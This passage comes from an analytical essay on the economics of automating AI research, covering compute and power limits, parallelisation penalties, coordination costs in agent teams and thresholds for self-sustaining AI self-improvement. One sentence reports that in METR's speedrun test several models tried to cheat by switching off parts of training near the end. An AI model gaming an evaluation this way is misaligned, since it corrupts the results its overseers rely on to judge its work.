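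The other physical limit is electricity. The chips in use in January 2026, equivalent to 15 million H100s, needed over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. Power is a limit mostly because it takes time to connect, and much less because of its price. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run, so even much more expensive electricity would add little to the total cost.

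These figures also give a rough up-front cost of creating a digital worker. A gigawatt powers chips equivalent to about 1.5 million H100s, which could run about 20 million digital workers at Epoch's central estimate for OpenAI. That is under $2,000 per worker. If the number of workers is instead at the bottom of Epoch's range, the cost is about $30,000 each.

### What runs now

Far fewer copies are used for research. If the 30,000 or so agents on Anthropic's main internal platform all worked without a break, they would log as many hours in a week as 126,000 people with 40-hour jobs. That is probably far more than the number of people who work on frontier AI worldwide. Epoch put the combined staff of the leading laboratories at about 10,000 in 2025, and not all of them were researchers.

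It is also less than a thousandth of the 33 million agents at the bottom of Li and Bye's range. Much of the hardware behind that estimate has yet to ship, and Anthropic will own only part of it, but a gap this wide suggests that the number of chips doesn't determine how many agents Anthropic uses for research. Most of the compute goes first to customers and training, and people still have to give the agents useful work and review the results.

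The hours also overstate the work. In November 2026 Epoch tested six models on real tasks from its own office, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which led its index of AI ability. None of them met Epoch's standard for its employees. So c is still unknown for an employee's whole job, and the estimates of millions of workers apply only to the parts of jobs that models can already do.

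## Whether many copies add up to a research workforce

A million copies of a model may not find ideas a million times as fast as one copy, even if a company has enough chips to run them all. In Jones's formula, multiplying the number of researchers by *k* multiplies the rate of new ideas by k^λ. The parallelisation penalty is the loss when λ is below 1, which is mild when a field doubles in size but severe when it grows a thousandfold.

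| λ | Rate of new ideas with twice the researchers | With 1,000 times the researchers | Researchers needed for 1,000 times the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 1,000 times | 1,000 times as many |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 32 times | 1 million times |
| 0.3 | 1.2 times | 8 times | 10 billion times |

At λ = 0.3, a laboratory that went from 1,000 researchers to a million equally good copies would work about 8 times as fast, even though its workforce had grown a thousandfold.

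### Estimates of λ

Nobody has a good estimate of λ for AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, include λ in their formula for algorithmic progress but assume only that it is at most 1. They use their data on four AI companies to estimate how well computing power can replace researchers.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates a related ratio, λ/(1 − φ), which determines how much a lasting increase in research effort eventually raises the level of technology. When progress is steady, the ratio equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. The efficiency of AI algorithms and the research effort spent improving them have both roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1. This is a rough guess, because AI companies don't publish how they divide their research spending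 between staff, experiments and running models.

A ratio of 1 fits λ = 1 with φ = 0 and λ = 0.3 with φ = 0.7 equally well. In both cases, a thousand times the effort eventually makes algorithms a thousand times as efficient as they would otherwise have been, but the gain comes much faster when λ is higher. If research effort of every kind, including experiments, suddenly grew a thousandfold from today's level and stayed there, algorithms would become twice as efficient in about 8 hours with λ = 1, about 9 days with λ = 0.5, and about a month with λ = 0.3. At the recent pace, doubling their efficiency takes seven or eight months.

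In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) explains why eight hours is hard to believe. Standard growth models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds progress by the same proportion however many there already are. Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, imagines trying to double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. No number of engineers could do it, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

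Trammell proposes that effective research depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the "parallelization technology" needed to divide, coordinate and recombine their work. He thinks researchers have usually been scarcer. If so, a λ estimated from past data is a poor guide to the ceiling set by parallelization technology, and he writes that hardly anyone has studied how fast that ceiling rises.

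### Duplicated ideas

Two laboratories that make the same discovery give the world only one discovery, unlike two factories that make the same car. Suppose a field has 100 equally promising experiments and 100 researchers who each pick one at random. On average, they try 63 different experiments. If there were 200 researchers, they would try 87, so twice the people do only 1.4 times as much useful work.

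A shared list of who is trying what would eliminate this loss, at least until there are more researchers than experiments. Human scientists keep such lists badly, partly because they compete for credit and partly because nobody has time to read everyone else's notes. AI copies have an advantage because, as Trammell notes, new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training, and presumably won't leave to found a rival company. But the companies would still compete, and three laboratories that keep their results secret could each run the same million experiments.

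### Steps that must follow one another

Some work has to wait for other work. Amdahl's law gives the resulting limit. If a share *p* of a project can be split among *n* workers and the rest can't be split at all, then:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

When a tenth of the project can't be split, the speed-up never exceeds tenfold.

| Copies | Speed-up when a tenth can't be split | λ over the last tenfold increase |
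|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 times | 0.72 |
| 100 | 9.2 times | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 times | 0.03 |

A company that measured λ on teams of up to ten agents would be far too optimistic about a thousand agents. In this example, λ averages 0.33 over the range from 1 to 1,000 copies.

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested whether the law holds for AI agents. They gave teams of one to five agents three kinds of coding project, each made up of 20 tasks. The most divisible kind had 18 tasks that were independent of one another, while the least divisible had 16 that depended on one another. Each agent knew its tasks in advance, which kept coordination to a minimum.

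By Amdahl's law, five agents could work at most 3.6 times as fast as one on the most divisible projects and 1.2 times as fast on the least divisible. Teams did gain more speed on more divisible projects, but their median speed-up on the most divisible ones was only 2.2. Most of that shortfall came from two of the three models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, while teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to the limit.

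AI could shorten some of the waiting. When one person has to finish thinking before another can start, a copy that thinks 14 times as fast removes most of the delay. Copies could also prepare several versions of the next step before the result of the current one is known, and discard those they don't need. But a training run contains long chains of calculations that each depend on the one before, so extra chips allow more runs at once but can't make any run shorter than its longest chain. Trammell expects only technical advances, such as faster chips, to reduce the time that chain takes. Laboratories outside AI have the same problem with cell cultures and crops, unless simulations can replace them.

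### The cost of coordination

In a team where everyone talks to everyone else, the number of pairs grows much faster than the team. Five members make 10 pairs, and a thousand make 499,500. The software engineer Frederick Brooks warned in *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

Copies can exchange messages almost instantly, but reading them still takes compute. If each of 1,000 copies sent every other copy a 200-token summary once an hour, each copy would read about 200,000 tokens an hour. That is as many as GPT-5 used on some software tasks that take a person an hour, so the copies could spend a large part of their capacity reading one another's summaries.

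In a second experiment, Mieczkowski and colleagues let the agents divide the tasks among themselves. The median speed-up fell from 1.36 with assigned tasks to 0.88, so the typical team was slower than a single agent. Agents edited the same file at the same time, overwrote each other's finished work and started tasks before the necessary earlier steps were done. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. Larger self-organised teams used more tokens but were no faster.

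Assigning the work in advance makes a team wait for its slowest member. The self-organised agents handled delays better, since a fast agent could pick up a task that a slow one had not started.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including web research, financial analysis and software engineering. The best team did 81 per cent better than a single agent on financial analysis, which splits easily into parts. Every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent on a planning game in which each step depends on earlier ones. Teams also tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could solve more than about 45 per cent of the tasks.

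Kim and colleagues gave the teams the same total compute as the single agent, so each team member had less to work with. That comparison suits a company deciding how to use a fixed budget, but λ describes what happens when the total grows. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) is a rare direct test of this. Doubling a team of o3-mini agents from 10 to 20 raised completed tasks from about 103 to 187, in a setting where agents gave up nothing by helping a teammate. That implies a λ of about 0.86, although results varied a lot between runs. Other models did much worse with the larger team, and the paper's measure of efficiency fell from 95 to 30 per cent for GPT-5-mini.

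Most proposed remedies copy human organisations. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) proposes a "surgical team", in which each agent has a fixed role, few agents talk to each other directly and a coordinator combines the results. If 1,000 agents report only to a coordinator, they need 1,000 channels, compared with about half a million if every agent talks to every other. The coordinator can become a bottleneck, but a company could add layers of coordinators, as large firms have layers of managers. The planning game is a harder case because reorganising the agents doesn't make sequential work divisible. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) cites similar failures in sequential reasoning and in work on shared code.

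### Shared blind spots

Suppose each researcher has a 10 per cent chance of thinking of the solution to a problem. If 100 researchers think independently, at least one of them will almost certainly find it. If they all have the same training and habits, the chance that any of them finds it could stay close to 10 per cent, because either all of them would think of it or none would. Adding more researchers like them would then barely raise the chance.

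A similar calculation applies to judgements, such as estimates of how promising an idea is. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of 0.2, the average of 1,000 or even a million copies' estimates is only about as accurate as the average of five independent ones.

Trammell thinks this is a severe limitation of current models. Even if every copy of Claude Fable 5 were as clever as Einstein, he writes, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Bohr, who disagreed about it. Letting copies talk to each other may make this worse, because language models tend to agree with whatever they are told.

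Companies can vary their copies more easily than they can vary people. The simplest way is to give copies different instructions or starting assumptions, though this may not change the model's underlying knowledge. A company could also mix models from several developers, or retrain some copies on different material. Trammell expects teams of AI eventually to become more varied than human teams. But copies are easy to coordinate partly because they are alike, and copies with different training would need longer explanations from each other.

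Pooled learning has a similar drawback. If every copy learns from what any copy discovers, no copy repeats a known mistake. But if one copy draws a wrong conclusion from a bad experiment, a million others may stop exploring the idea too. Kim and colleagues found that errors multiplied 17-fold in teams whose members worked separately with nobody checking their work, and about 4-fold in teams with a central coordinator. A shared memory therefore needs checks on what goes into it.

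### Many questions or one question

The penalty is smallest when copies work on separate questions. A thousand copies can look for treatments for a thousand rare diseases without waiting for each other, and one failed search doesn't affect the rest. The field could then make close to a thousand times as many discoveries a year, though the typical discovery would be worth less if people had already chosen the most valuable questions. Each patient would still wait as long as one copy takes to find a treatment for their disease.

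Large engineering projects can also be split among many AI agents. Agents took 11 days to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, into the programming language Rust, using about 50 workflows supervised by one engineer. They can work on different parts of a translation because the old program already shows what each part has to do and they can compare their results with it, but research rarely has an original to compare against.

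*Infrathon* (2026) compares one agent working for a long time with several agents working separately for less time. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 tried to speed up the software that AI systems run on. Either one agent worked for the full period, or two agents each worked for half of it or four for a quarter, and only the best of their results counted. Each approach got the same total chip time. The single long run won 9 of the 12 comparisons, including all four on whole systems. On the smallest components, the best of four short runs scored about as well as the long run in a quarter of the time.

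The short runs could not share what they found, so a team with a good shared memory might do better. Still, the result fits the general pattern that several tries are a good replacement for more time when the work involves finding one clever change, but a poor one when each improvement depends on understanding the last.

AI research lies between the two cases. Different teams in a laboratory improve data, training methods, chip software and evaluations at the same time. But all of these feed into one model, and the laboratory learns whether the improvements work together only when it trains that model.

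### Quickly falling returns

Even a single agent soon runs out of improvements it can find. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy set up "autoresearch", in which an agent repeatedly changed the training code of a small language model, trained the model for about five minutes on one chip, and checked whether the result improved. In about two days it tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that worked, which together cut the time to train a model to GPT-2's level by about 11 per cent. Karpathy had missed them in months of tuning the code by hand.

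More agents could have finished sooner, but how much sooner depends on how the changes interact. If all 20 successful changes are independent, 700 chips could test everything in five minutes. If each successful change has to be in place before the next trial, the work takes at least 20 rounds, or 100 minutes. The speed-up is then at most 35-fold, however many copies take part.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such agents to robots picking apples. The robot is cheap and fast but reaches only the lower branches, while a person can reach them all. With *h* for the share of apples within the robot's reach:

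share of apples left = h · e^(−(H + M)) + (1 − h) · e^(−H)

Here H is people's search effort and M is machines' search effort, each adjusted for how quickly it finds apples. If h is 0.4 and no people take part, machines with M at 2 pick 35 per cent of the apples. Doubling M raises this to 39 per cent, and multiplying M by a thousand raises it to 40 per cent. People with H at 2 would pick 86 per cent.

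Cunningham and Shetty roughly estimated that agents in March 2026 could add the equivalent of a week to a month of a professional's work to a problem that people had already optimised. Running a second agent doesn't add another month, because it finds the same improvements. The cheapest plan is to spend on agents first and switch to people when extra spending on agents would achieve no more than the same spending on people. A new model that can find harder improvements brings another burst of progress, followed by another slowdown. The mathematician Terence Tao described a similar pattern in Paul Erdős's open problems, where AI helped solve about fifty and about 600 remained.

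The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, shows the difference between harder and easier discoveries. Muon, a training method that people invented in 2024, cut the time by 21 per cent, and large AI developers have since adopted it. Two contributions from AI systems, both standard programming tricks, saved about 1 per cent each.

METR used the speedrun to define an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become better value than an AI agent. It estimates how much improvement each dollar buys from people and from agents, counting wages, experiments and the cost of running the AI, and finds where the two curves cross. METR estimated very roughly that each further 1 per cent gain in speed costs $2,500 in human labour.

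According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the agents started from a version that people had already improved dozens of times, and each could spend up to $10,000. Their horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, compared with about $250,000 of human effort over the whole contest. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a real gain of about 1.5 per cent. Several models tried to cheat, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the end.

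Newer models have already exceeded these figures on other tasks. In *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI chooses and runs experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 did better than human experts on four tasks, and at lower cost, at every budget tested. This is compatible with the apple-picking model, because skilled people have been improving the speedrun for two years, while the *TasteVal* tasks may still have plenty of easy improvements left. It also means that the reach of the best agents has grown quickly since March, and any estimate of it goes out of date within months.

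A weak point in Cunningham and Shetty's model is its assumption that the agents' reach stays fixed while they work. They acknowledge that each discovery by a person can bring new apples within the robot's reach. An agent that learns from its own failures might also extend its reach. If that happened, extra copies would keep adding to progress for longer.

Neither the model nor METR's test measures λ, which describes the parallelisation penalty, the loss from many researchers working at the same time. In both, returns fall as an agent spends more because the remaining improvements are harder to find or beyond its reach. A company can extend that reach with a better model and reduce the parallelisation penalty with better organisation.

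### What copies would need to work as a research organisation

A research organisation of copies would have to divide a question into largely independent pieces that are worth doing. That takes judgement, and agents have so far shown less judgement than engineering skill.

The organisation running the copies would also need a record of everything they had tried, including failures, detailed enough for another copy to tell a bad idea from a badly run test. A person, or a copy with different training, would have to check results before thousands of other copies built on them. The organisation would have to move copies between questions as results came in, keep some on unpopular approaches, and leave chips idle or use them to serve customers when more copies would only repeat work.

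Companies have begun to build parts of this. Trammell gives Anthropic's software for teams of agents as an example of parallelisation technology. He expects a large one-time gain when research passes from people to machines, because copies are much easier to coordinate. After that, progress depends on whether the methods of coordination keep improving. If they improve as fast as the number of copies grows, research speeds up as the standard models predict. If they improve more slowly than the number of copies grows but faster than technology as a whole, research still accelerates, but later. If they improve more slowly than technology as a whole, automation may raise the rate of progress without making it keep rising.

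Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, for the same fixed time, and measuring how much faster they progress. Comparing groups of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 agents would show where extra copies stop helping, and repeating the test with better coordination software would show whether that point moves. Each group would also need experimental compute in proportion to its size, so that a shortage of chips isn't mistaken for crowding.

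## Computing power as a limit on automated AI research

A shortage of equipment should limit AI research less than other fields, because AI research needs no reagents, patients or telescopes. The automated researchers and the AI systems they study would both run on chips, and each discovery can make the same chips do more. Premise 4 is therefore most likely to hold in AI research, and if it fails there, it will probably fail in chemistry and medicine too.

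### Why ideas have to be tried on chips

Researchers usually can't tell without experiments whether a change to the training process will produce a better model. They train one small model with the change and one without it, compare the two, and repeat the comparison at larger sizes before risking the change in an expensive final run.

All this testing costs far more than the final runs. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development in 2024 at about $5 billion. Only 9.6 per cent of that paid for the final runs of models that OpenAI released, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). The rest went on experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and similar work. The final runs took 22.6 per cent at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they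 listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than in a final run, so the final runs' share of the calculations is probably higher than their share of the spending.

At $2 an hour, the other nine tenths of OpenAI's budget would rent about 250,000 H100 chips for a year. A thousand researchers sharing them would have 250 chips each, while a million AI copies would each have one chip for six hours a day. Six hours is enough for about 70 of the five-minute runs in Karpathy's autoresearch project, but those runs trained a tiny model.

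AI 2027, which forecasts very fast progress, also predicts that experiments will need more chips than thinking will. In its forecast, the leading company uses 35 per cent of its compute for its AI researchers' experiments and only 5 to 10 per cent to run the researchers themselves.

### Whether thinking can replace experiments

A good researcher may need fewer experiments than a bad one to make the same discovery. If so, more or better thinking can partly make up for a shortage of chips. Whitfill and Wu set out how much depends on this, using a version of Jones's formula:

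progress per year = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

Here A is the efficiency of a company's algorithms, K is its experimental compute, L is cognitive labour and θ is a constant. As before, φ measures how past discoveries affect the search for new ones, and λ is below 1 if there is a parallelisation penalty. F combines compute and labour with a constant elasticity of substitution, *e*.

Before AGI, L is the company's human staff. Once AI can fully replace a researcher, L also includes copies of the AI, whose number grows with A. Better algorithms therefore allow more copies, which search for still better algorithms. Whitfill and Wu hold the numbers of people and chips fixed and ask when this loop makes progress explosive, meaning that the growth rate of A rises without limit.

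| Elasticity *e* between compute and thinking | Condition for explosive progress |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ is above 1, where γ is compute's weight in F |
| Above 1 | φ + λ is above 1 |

When *e* is below 1, adding copies raises research effort only up to a ceiling set by K, because the copies run short of experiments. Progress can then explode only if φ is above 1, meaning that past discoveries make new ones easier fast enough to cause an explosion without growing research effort. But in that case a fixed number of human researchers could have caused an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

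When *e* is above 1, thinking can substitute for experiments, and the condition is much easier to meet. If φ is 0.5, for example, any λ above 0.5 is enough. If *e* is exactly 1 and compute makes up two thirds of research effort, then with the same φ, even the maximum λ of 1 gives a total of 0.83, below the required 1.

Whitfill and Wu estimated *e* from how much more compute per employee AI companies used as computing got cheaper relative to wages. They report 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, though the years they list for each company add up to 25. They took staff numbers from a business database and chip prices from rental rates. Reliable wage data existed only for DeepMind and for OpenAI's early years, so they filled the gaps using job advertisements and salary websites.

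Whitfill and Wu first estimated an elasticity of substitution between compute and thinking of 2.58, which makes the two good substitutes. They then repeated the estimate on the assumption that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models, and got −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinkers add nothing without extra experiments.

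The same spending can support both conclusions. Suppose that a company's wages stay the same over several years while the following changes take place.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a calculation | 1 | 0.1 |
| Size of the largest training run | 1 | 100 |
| Price of a run of that size | 1 | 10 |
| Calculations per employee | 1 | 50 |
| Runs of that size per employee | 1 | 0.5 |

The implied elasticity is 1.7 if compute is measured in calculations, which became ten times cheaper while the company's use of them per employee rose 50-fold. It is only 0.3 if compute is measured in full-sized runs, because these became ten times more expensive and the company cut its use only by half.

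Whitfill and Wu say that it isn't obvious which version is right. The data are better for the first, but adding the size of training runs to the equation changed the estimate completely, which shouldn't have happened if the first version were correct. The first estimate also falls to 1.49 if they use only the years from 2020, and to 0.89 if they calculate compute prices differently. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, the threshold between complements and substitutes.

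### The ratio behind the estimates

Companies don't publish their experimental compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute. They took this ratio from a news report that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training and $1 billion on research in 2024. Epoch notes that the $1 billion is part of a larger cost spread over several years, and that nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates training from research. By Denain and Wu's figures, the rest of OpenAI's research computing cost about nine times as much as its final training runs, so the assumed ratio may be too low by a factor of nearly 30.

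An error of the same proportion every year wouldn't affect the estimates, but one that changed over time would affect them a lot. In the example above, the two elasticities were 1.7 and 0.3. They would be 1.2 and 0.8 if experimental compute had really grown three times more slowly than the company's figures showed, and 2.2 and −0.2 if it had grown three times faster.

The assumption weakens the second estimate more. If experimental compute is always a third of training compute, every company has enough compute each year for exactly a third of a full-sized experiment. The equation then uses training compute to explain a figure calculated from training compute, which probably accounts for much of its near-perfect fit. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate in particular could be badly wrong. Neither number is strong evidence, though the exercise shows what researchers would need to measure.

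*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that companies randomly assign extra researchers to some teams and extra compute to others. Because this experiment would be expensive, the paper also suggests asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

### How much a shortage of chips would cost

Even if compute and thinking are complements, progress could speed up a lot before a shortage of chips stopped it. The table shows how many times faster research would go if thinking increased and experimental compute stayed fixed, assuming that each initially accounts for half of research costs and that there is no parallelisation penalty.

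| Elasticity *e* | 1,000 times as much thinking | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 4.5 times | 5 times |
| 0.83 | 10 times | About 30 times |
| 1 | 32 times | Unlimited |
| 2.58 | 330 times | Unlimited |

Epoch AI researchers have used an estimate of *e* from American manufacturing, 0.7, to argue that a shortage of compute would soon stop an acceleration that relied on better software alone. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson replies that AI research is probably different, with *e* most likely between 0.83 and 1. In that range, limited compute would hardly slow the early stages of an acceleration, but could matter a great deal once the amount of thinking had increased 100,000-fold.

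Davidson argues in part that the estimates from manufacturing come from small changes in the number of workers, not from workers becoming smarter or thinking faster. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best one. Very able researchers could choose better experiments, stop the hopeless ones early and learn more from each. A washing-machine factory has far fewer ways to make up for limited equipment with better thinking.

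His other main argument is that the number of experiments can grow even when the number of chips is fixed. Forethought, a research organisation, also points out that better algorithms have reduced the computing power experiments need. If an algorithm does the same work with half the computing power, a company can run twice as many copies and twice as many experiments at the same time. Both inputs then grow with A, so research effort does too, and the condition for explosive progress becomes φ + λ > 1 whatever the value of *e*.

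That argument fails if experiments have to be nearly as large as the company's biggest training run. Companies usually use better algorithms to make their biggest model more capable, so the company could run no more full-sized experiments than before. It could avoid this for a time by keeping its best model's ability fixed and reducing the computing power it needs, but this would give the company more copies of the model without making them more capable.

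Davidson doubts that researchers need experiments as large as the biggest training runs. Over the past ten years, those runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the available chips could run fewer and fewer experiments of that size. If such experiments were essential, he argues, algorithmic progress should have slowed down.

He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10 to 40 per cent. He defines such an explosion as better software alone improving training, in less than a year, as much as a 100,000-fold increase in compute would.

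A comment on the post objects that the formula assumes people and chips are about equally scarce now. A laboratory with today's chips and a single slow researcher could have used the formula to conclude, absurdly, that unlimited help would make progress only a few times faster. The same objection applies to Davidson. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that researchers' salaries account for about a third of the cost of training models. If thinking's share is a third, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.83 drops from about 30 times to about 8.

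### Algorithms that need scale

There may be another reason why algorithms kept improving while full-sized experiments became rarer. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier estimate that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. By training small models with and without the period's main innovations, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. They estimate that the innovations they did not test add less than another tenfold gain, so most of the 22,000-fold gain remains unexplained.

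Gundlach and colleagues found much of the missing efficiency gain by making the models bigger. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM. In their experiments, the Transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one, and they calculate that it would have been about 77 times as efficient at the scale of 2017 models. They estimate that the Transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between larger models and more training text account for 88 per cent of the gain they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. They conclude that further gains of this sort need continued investment in compute.

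*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to the scale of the largest training run. In that case, AI researchers at a company short of chips could invent excellent algorithms but couldn't benefit from them until the company got more chips.

It also affects whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. A researcher who compared the Transformer with the LSTM only at the smallest scale would have underestimated the Transformer's advantage tenfold. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a post about research at the University of Chicago, reports roughly the same pattern, since the algorithms that help most at scale take the most compute to find and check.

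However, Gundlach and colleagues' method gives some support to Davidson. Their largest Transformer had only about 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which is tiny by current standards, but comparing several sizes showed them that the Transformer's advantage grew with size. AI researchers could use the same method to judge which new ideas to test at a larger scale, though this would be harder for them because Gundlach and colleagues already knew that the Transformer had succeeded.

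Developers may also have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected to have more chips each year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that if compute stopped growing, AI researchers might look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. Nobody knows how many such algorithms are left to find.

### Measuring the feedback loop

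The same paper tries to calculate whether AI contributes enough to AI research for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in human labour or compute, which it calls self-sustaining acceleration. Full automation of research would not guarantee this. The paper criticises Good for assuming that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably cause an intelligence explosion, since each improvement might be harder to find than the last.

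The loop has three links. More research effort produces better algorithms, better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models add to research effort. To measure capability, the paper uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is:

return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points from better algorithms > 1

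The first term is the ratio λ/(1 − φ) from Jones's formula, which the paper takes to be about 1. The last term is about 6.5, which means that tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 7 points. The loop therefore sustains itself if each point adds at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so by this calculation switching to the newer model would have had to increase Anthropic's research effort by about 15 per cent for the loop to sustain itself.

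The paper then roughly estimates the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when the evidence didn't clearly show that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. Spread evenly over 16 points, that is about 9 per cent per point. The three terms multiply to about 0.56, well short of 1.

A loop of this strength still amplifies progress. If algorithms became 10 per cent more efficient, the better models would eventually add about 5.6 per cent more, then about 3 per cent, and so on, for a total of around 23 per cent. If the product were above 1, each round would add more than the last.

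### Which inputs are guesses

The paper acknowledges that the fourfold gain is very likely too high. The figure also describes engineers' own work, but research depends on experiments as well. If people account for a third of research effort and *e* is 1, a fourfold gain for people raises total effort about 1.6 times, or 3 per cent per point. That is close to the 1.7-fold speed-up that outside estimates imply for Anthropic's research in 2026.

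The value of a point may also have risen recently, which the average would not show. If the first 12 points doubled researchers' productivity and the last 4 doubled it again, each of those last points would be worth about 17 per cent, enough to pass the threshold. The paper says the value of a point has probably been rising, so it doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

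The return to research is also uncertain, because it is based on algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year, which is only one of several estimates the paper lists. The last column of the table gives the threshold for each estimate, with research effort tripling every year in all cases.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
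|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Basic training of small models | 42% |
| 2.5 times | Basic training of the largest models | 18% |
| 3 times | Basic training (the paper's choice) | 15% |
| 3.5 times | The whole process of building a model | 13% |
| 10 times | The whole process of building a model | 7% |

The 9 per cent figure is already over the threshold if the last estimate is right, but the loop is far too weak if progress with a fixed number of chips is closer to the first. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold, which would lower the return and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had risen 100-fold in six months. The paper leaves this out because nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on each input.

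A second way to estimate the value of an ECI point is to multiply the share of research spending that pays for running AI models by a number between 0.15 and 0.3, which gives the extra effort per point. The multiplier comes from older studies of how far extra inference compute can make up for a weaker model. To reach the 15 per cent threshold, a company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running models. The leading company in AI 2027's forecast falls well short of that, since it uses several times as much compute for experiments as for running its AI researchers.

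In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call its calibration very loose and a first draft. They are least certain about how better models affect the rate of algorithmic progress, and they say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds a similar threshold with a different model. He compares the feedback from better AI with the rate at which further progress gets harder, and calls the result a reproduction number, by analogy with an epidemic. When this number is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next generation of models. In his simplest model, extra chips or staff speed up progress without changing the number. Rapid progress is therefore poor evidence of self-sustaining acceleration, and AI self-improvement could pass the threshold before anyone noticed a change of pace.

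The time it takes to develop a new model also limits how fast the effect can build. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and a new generation takes six months, the extra progress can double no faster than about every ten months, however many researchers there are. Burtsev adds that companies learn from one another, so an industry could pass the threshold even if no single company did. For example, if two laboratories each had a reproduction number of 0.6 on their own and each gained another 0.5 from the other's discoveries, the pair would reach 1.1.

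### Narrow and broad capabilities

A loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. AI will probably improve some parts of training much more than others, and by Amdahl's law the parts it improves least would limit the gain. Some parts are also near a natural limit. For example, software that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the result a "growth spurt", which ends unless AI starts to improve the slower parts too.

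The paper also distinguishes narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The loop needs only the narrow kind, so AI could keep getting better at making AI cheaper to train without improving nearly as fast at law, medicine or management. The paper predicts the fastest progress in work that is easy to check, including software, games, mathematics and some computational chemistry. So far, agents have also done best on research questions where results can be scored.

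Data is one reason for the difference. A company can check a new algorithm on its own chips within hours, but to improve a model's medical advice it may need records of what happened to patients. The paper cites an argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, through better selection of training text and better practice tasks for models. AI may be able to produce some of that data, for instance by designing practice tasks, which is easiest when a computer can mark the answers.

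Narrow progress could still lead to broad progress. In the paper's example, an AI system trying to raise its benchmark scores discovers how to make models learn from very few examples and keep learning while in use. Such models could learn a new job from modest experience, much as a person does, so a shortage of data would matter far less. Until someone finds a method like that, a company's training costs could fall faster every month without its models improving any faster at a chemist's job.

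## What limits science when thinking is cheap

Whether or not chips limit automated AI research, most other scientists also need things that chips can't provide. A biologist waits for cells to grow, a doctor waits for patients to recover or relapse, and a particle physicist waits for a bigger accelerator. Premise 4 holds in these fields only if the waiting is a small part of the work or better thinking can shorten it.

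### Marginal returns to intelligence

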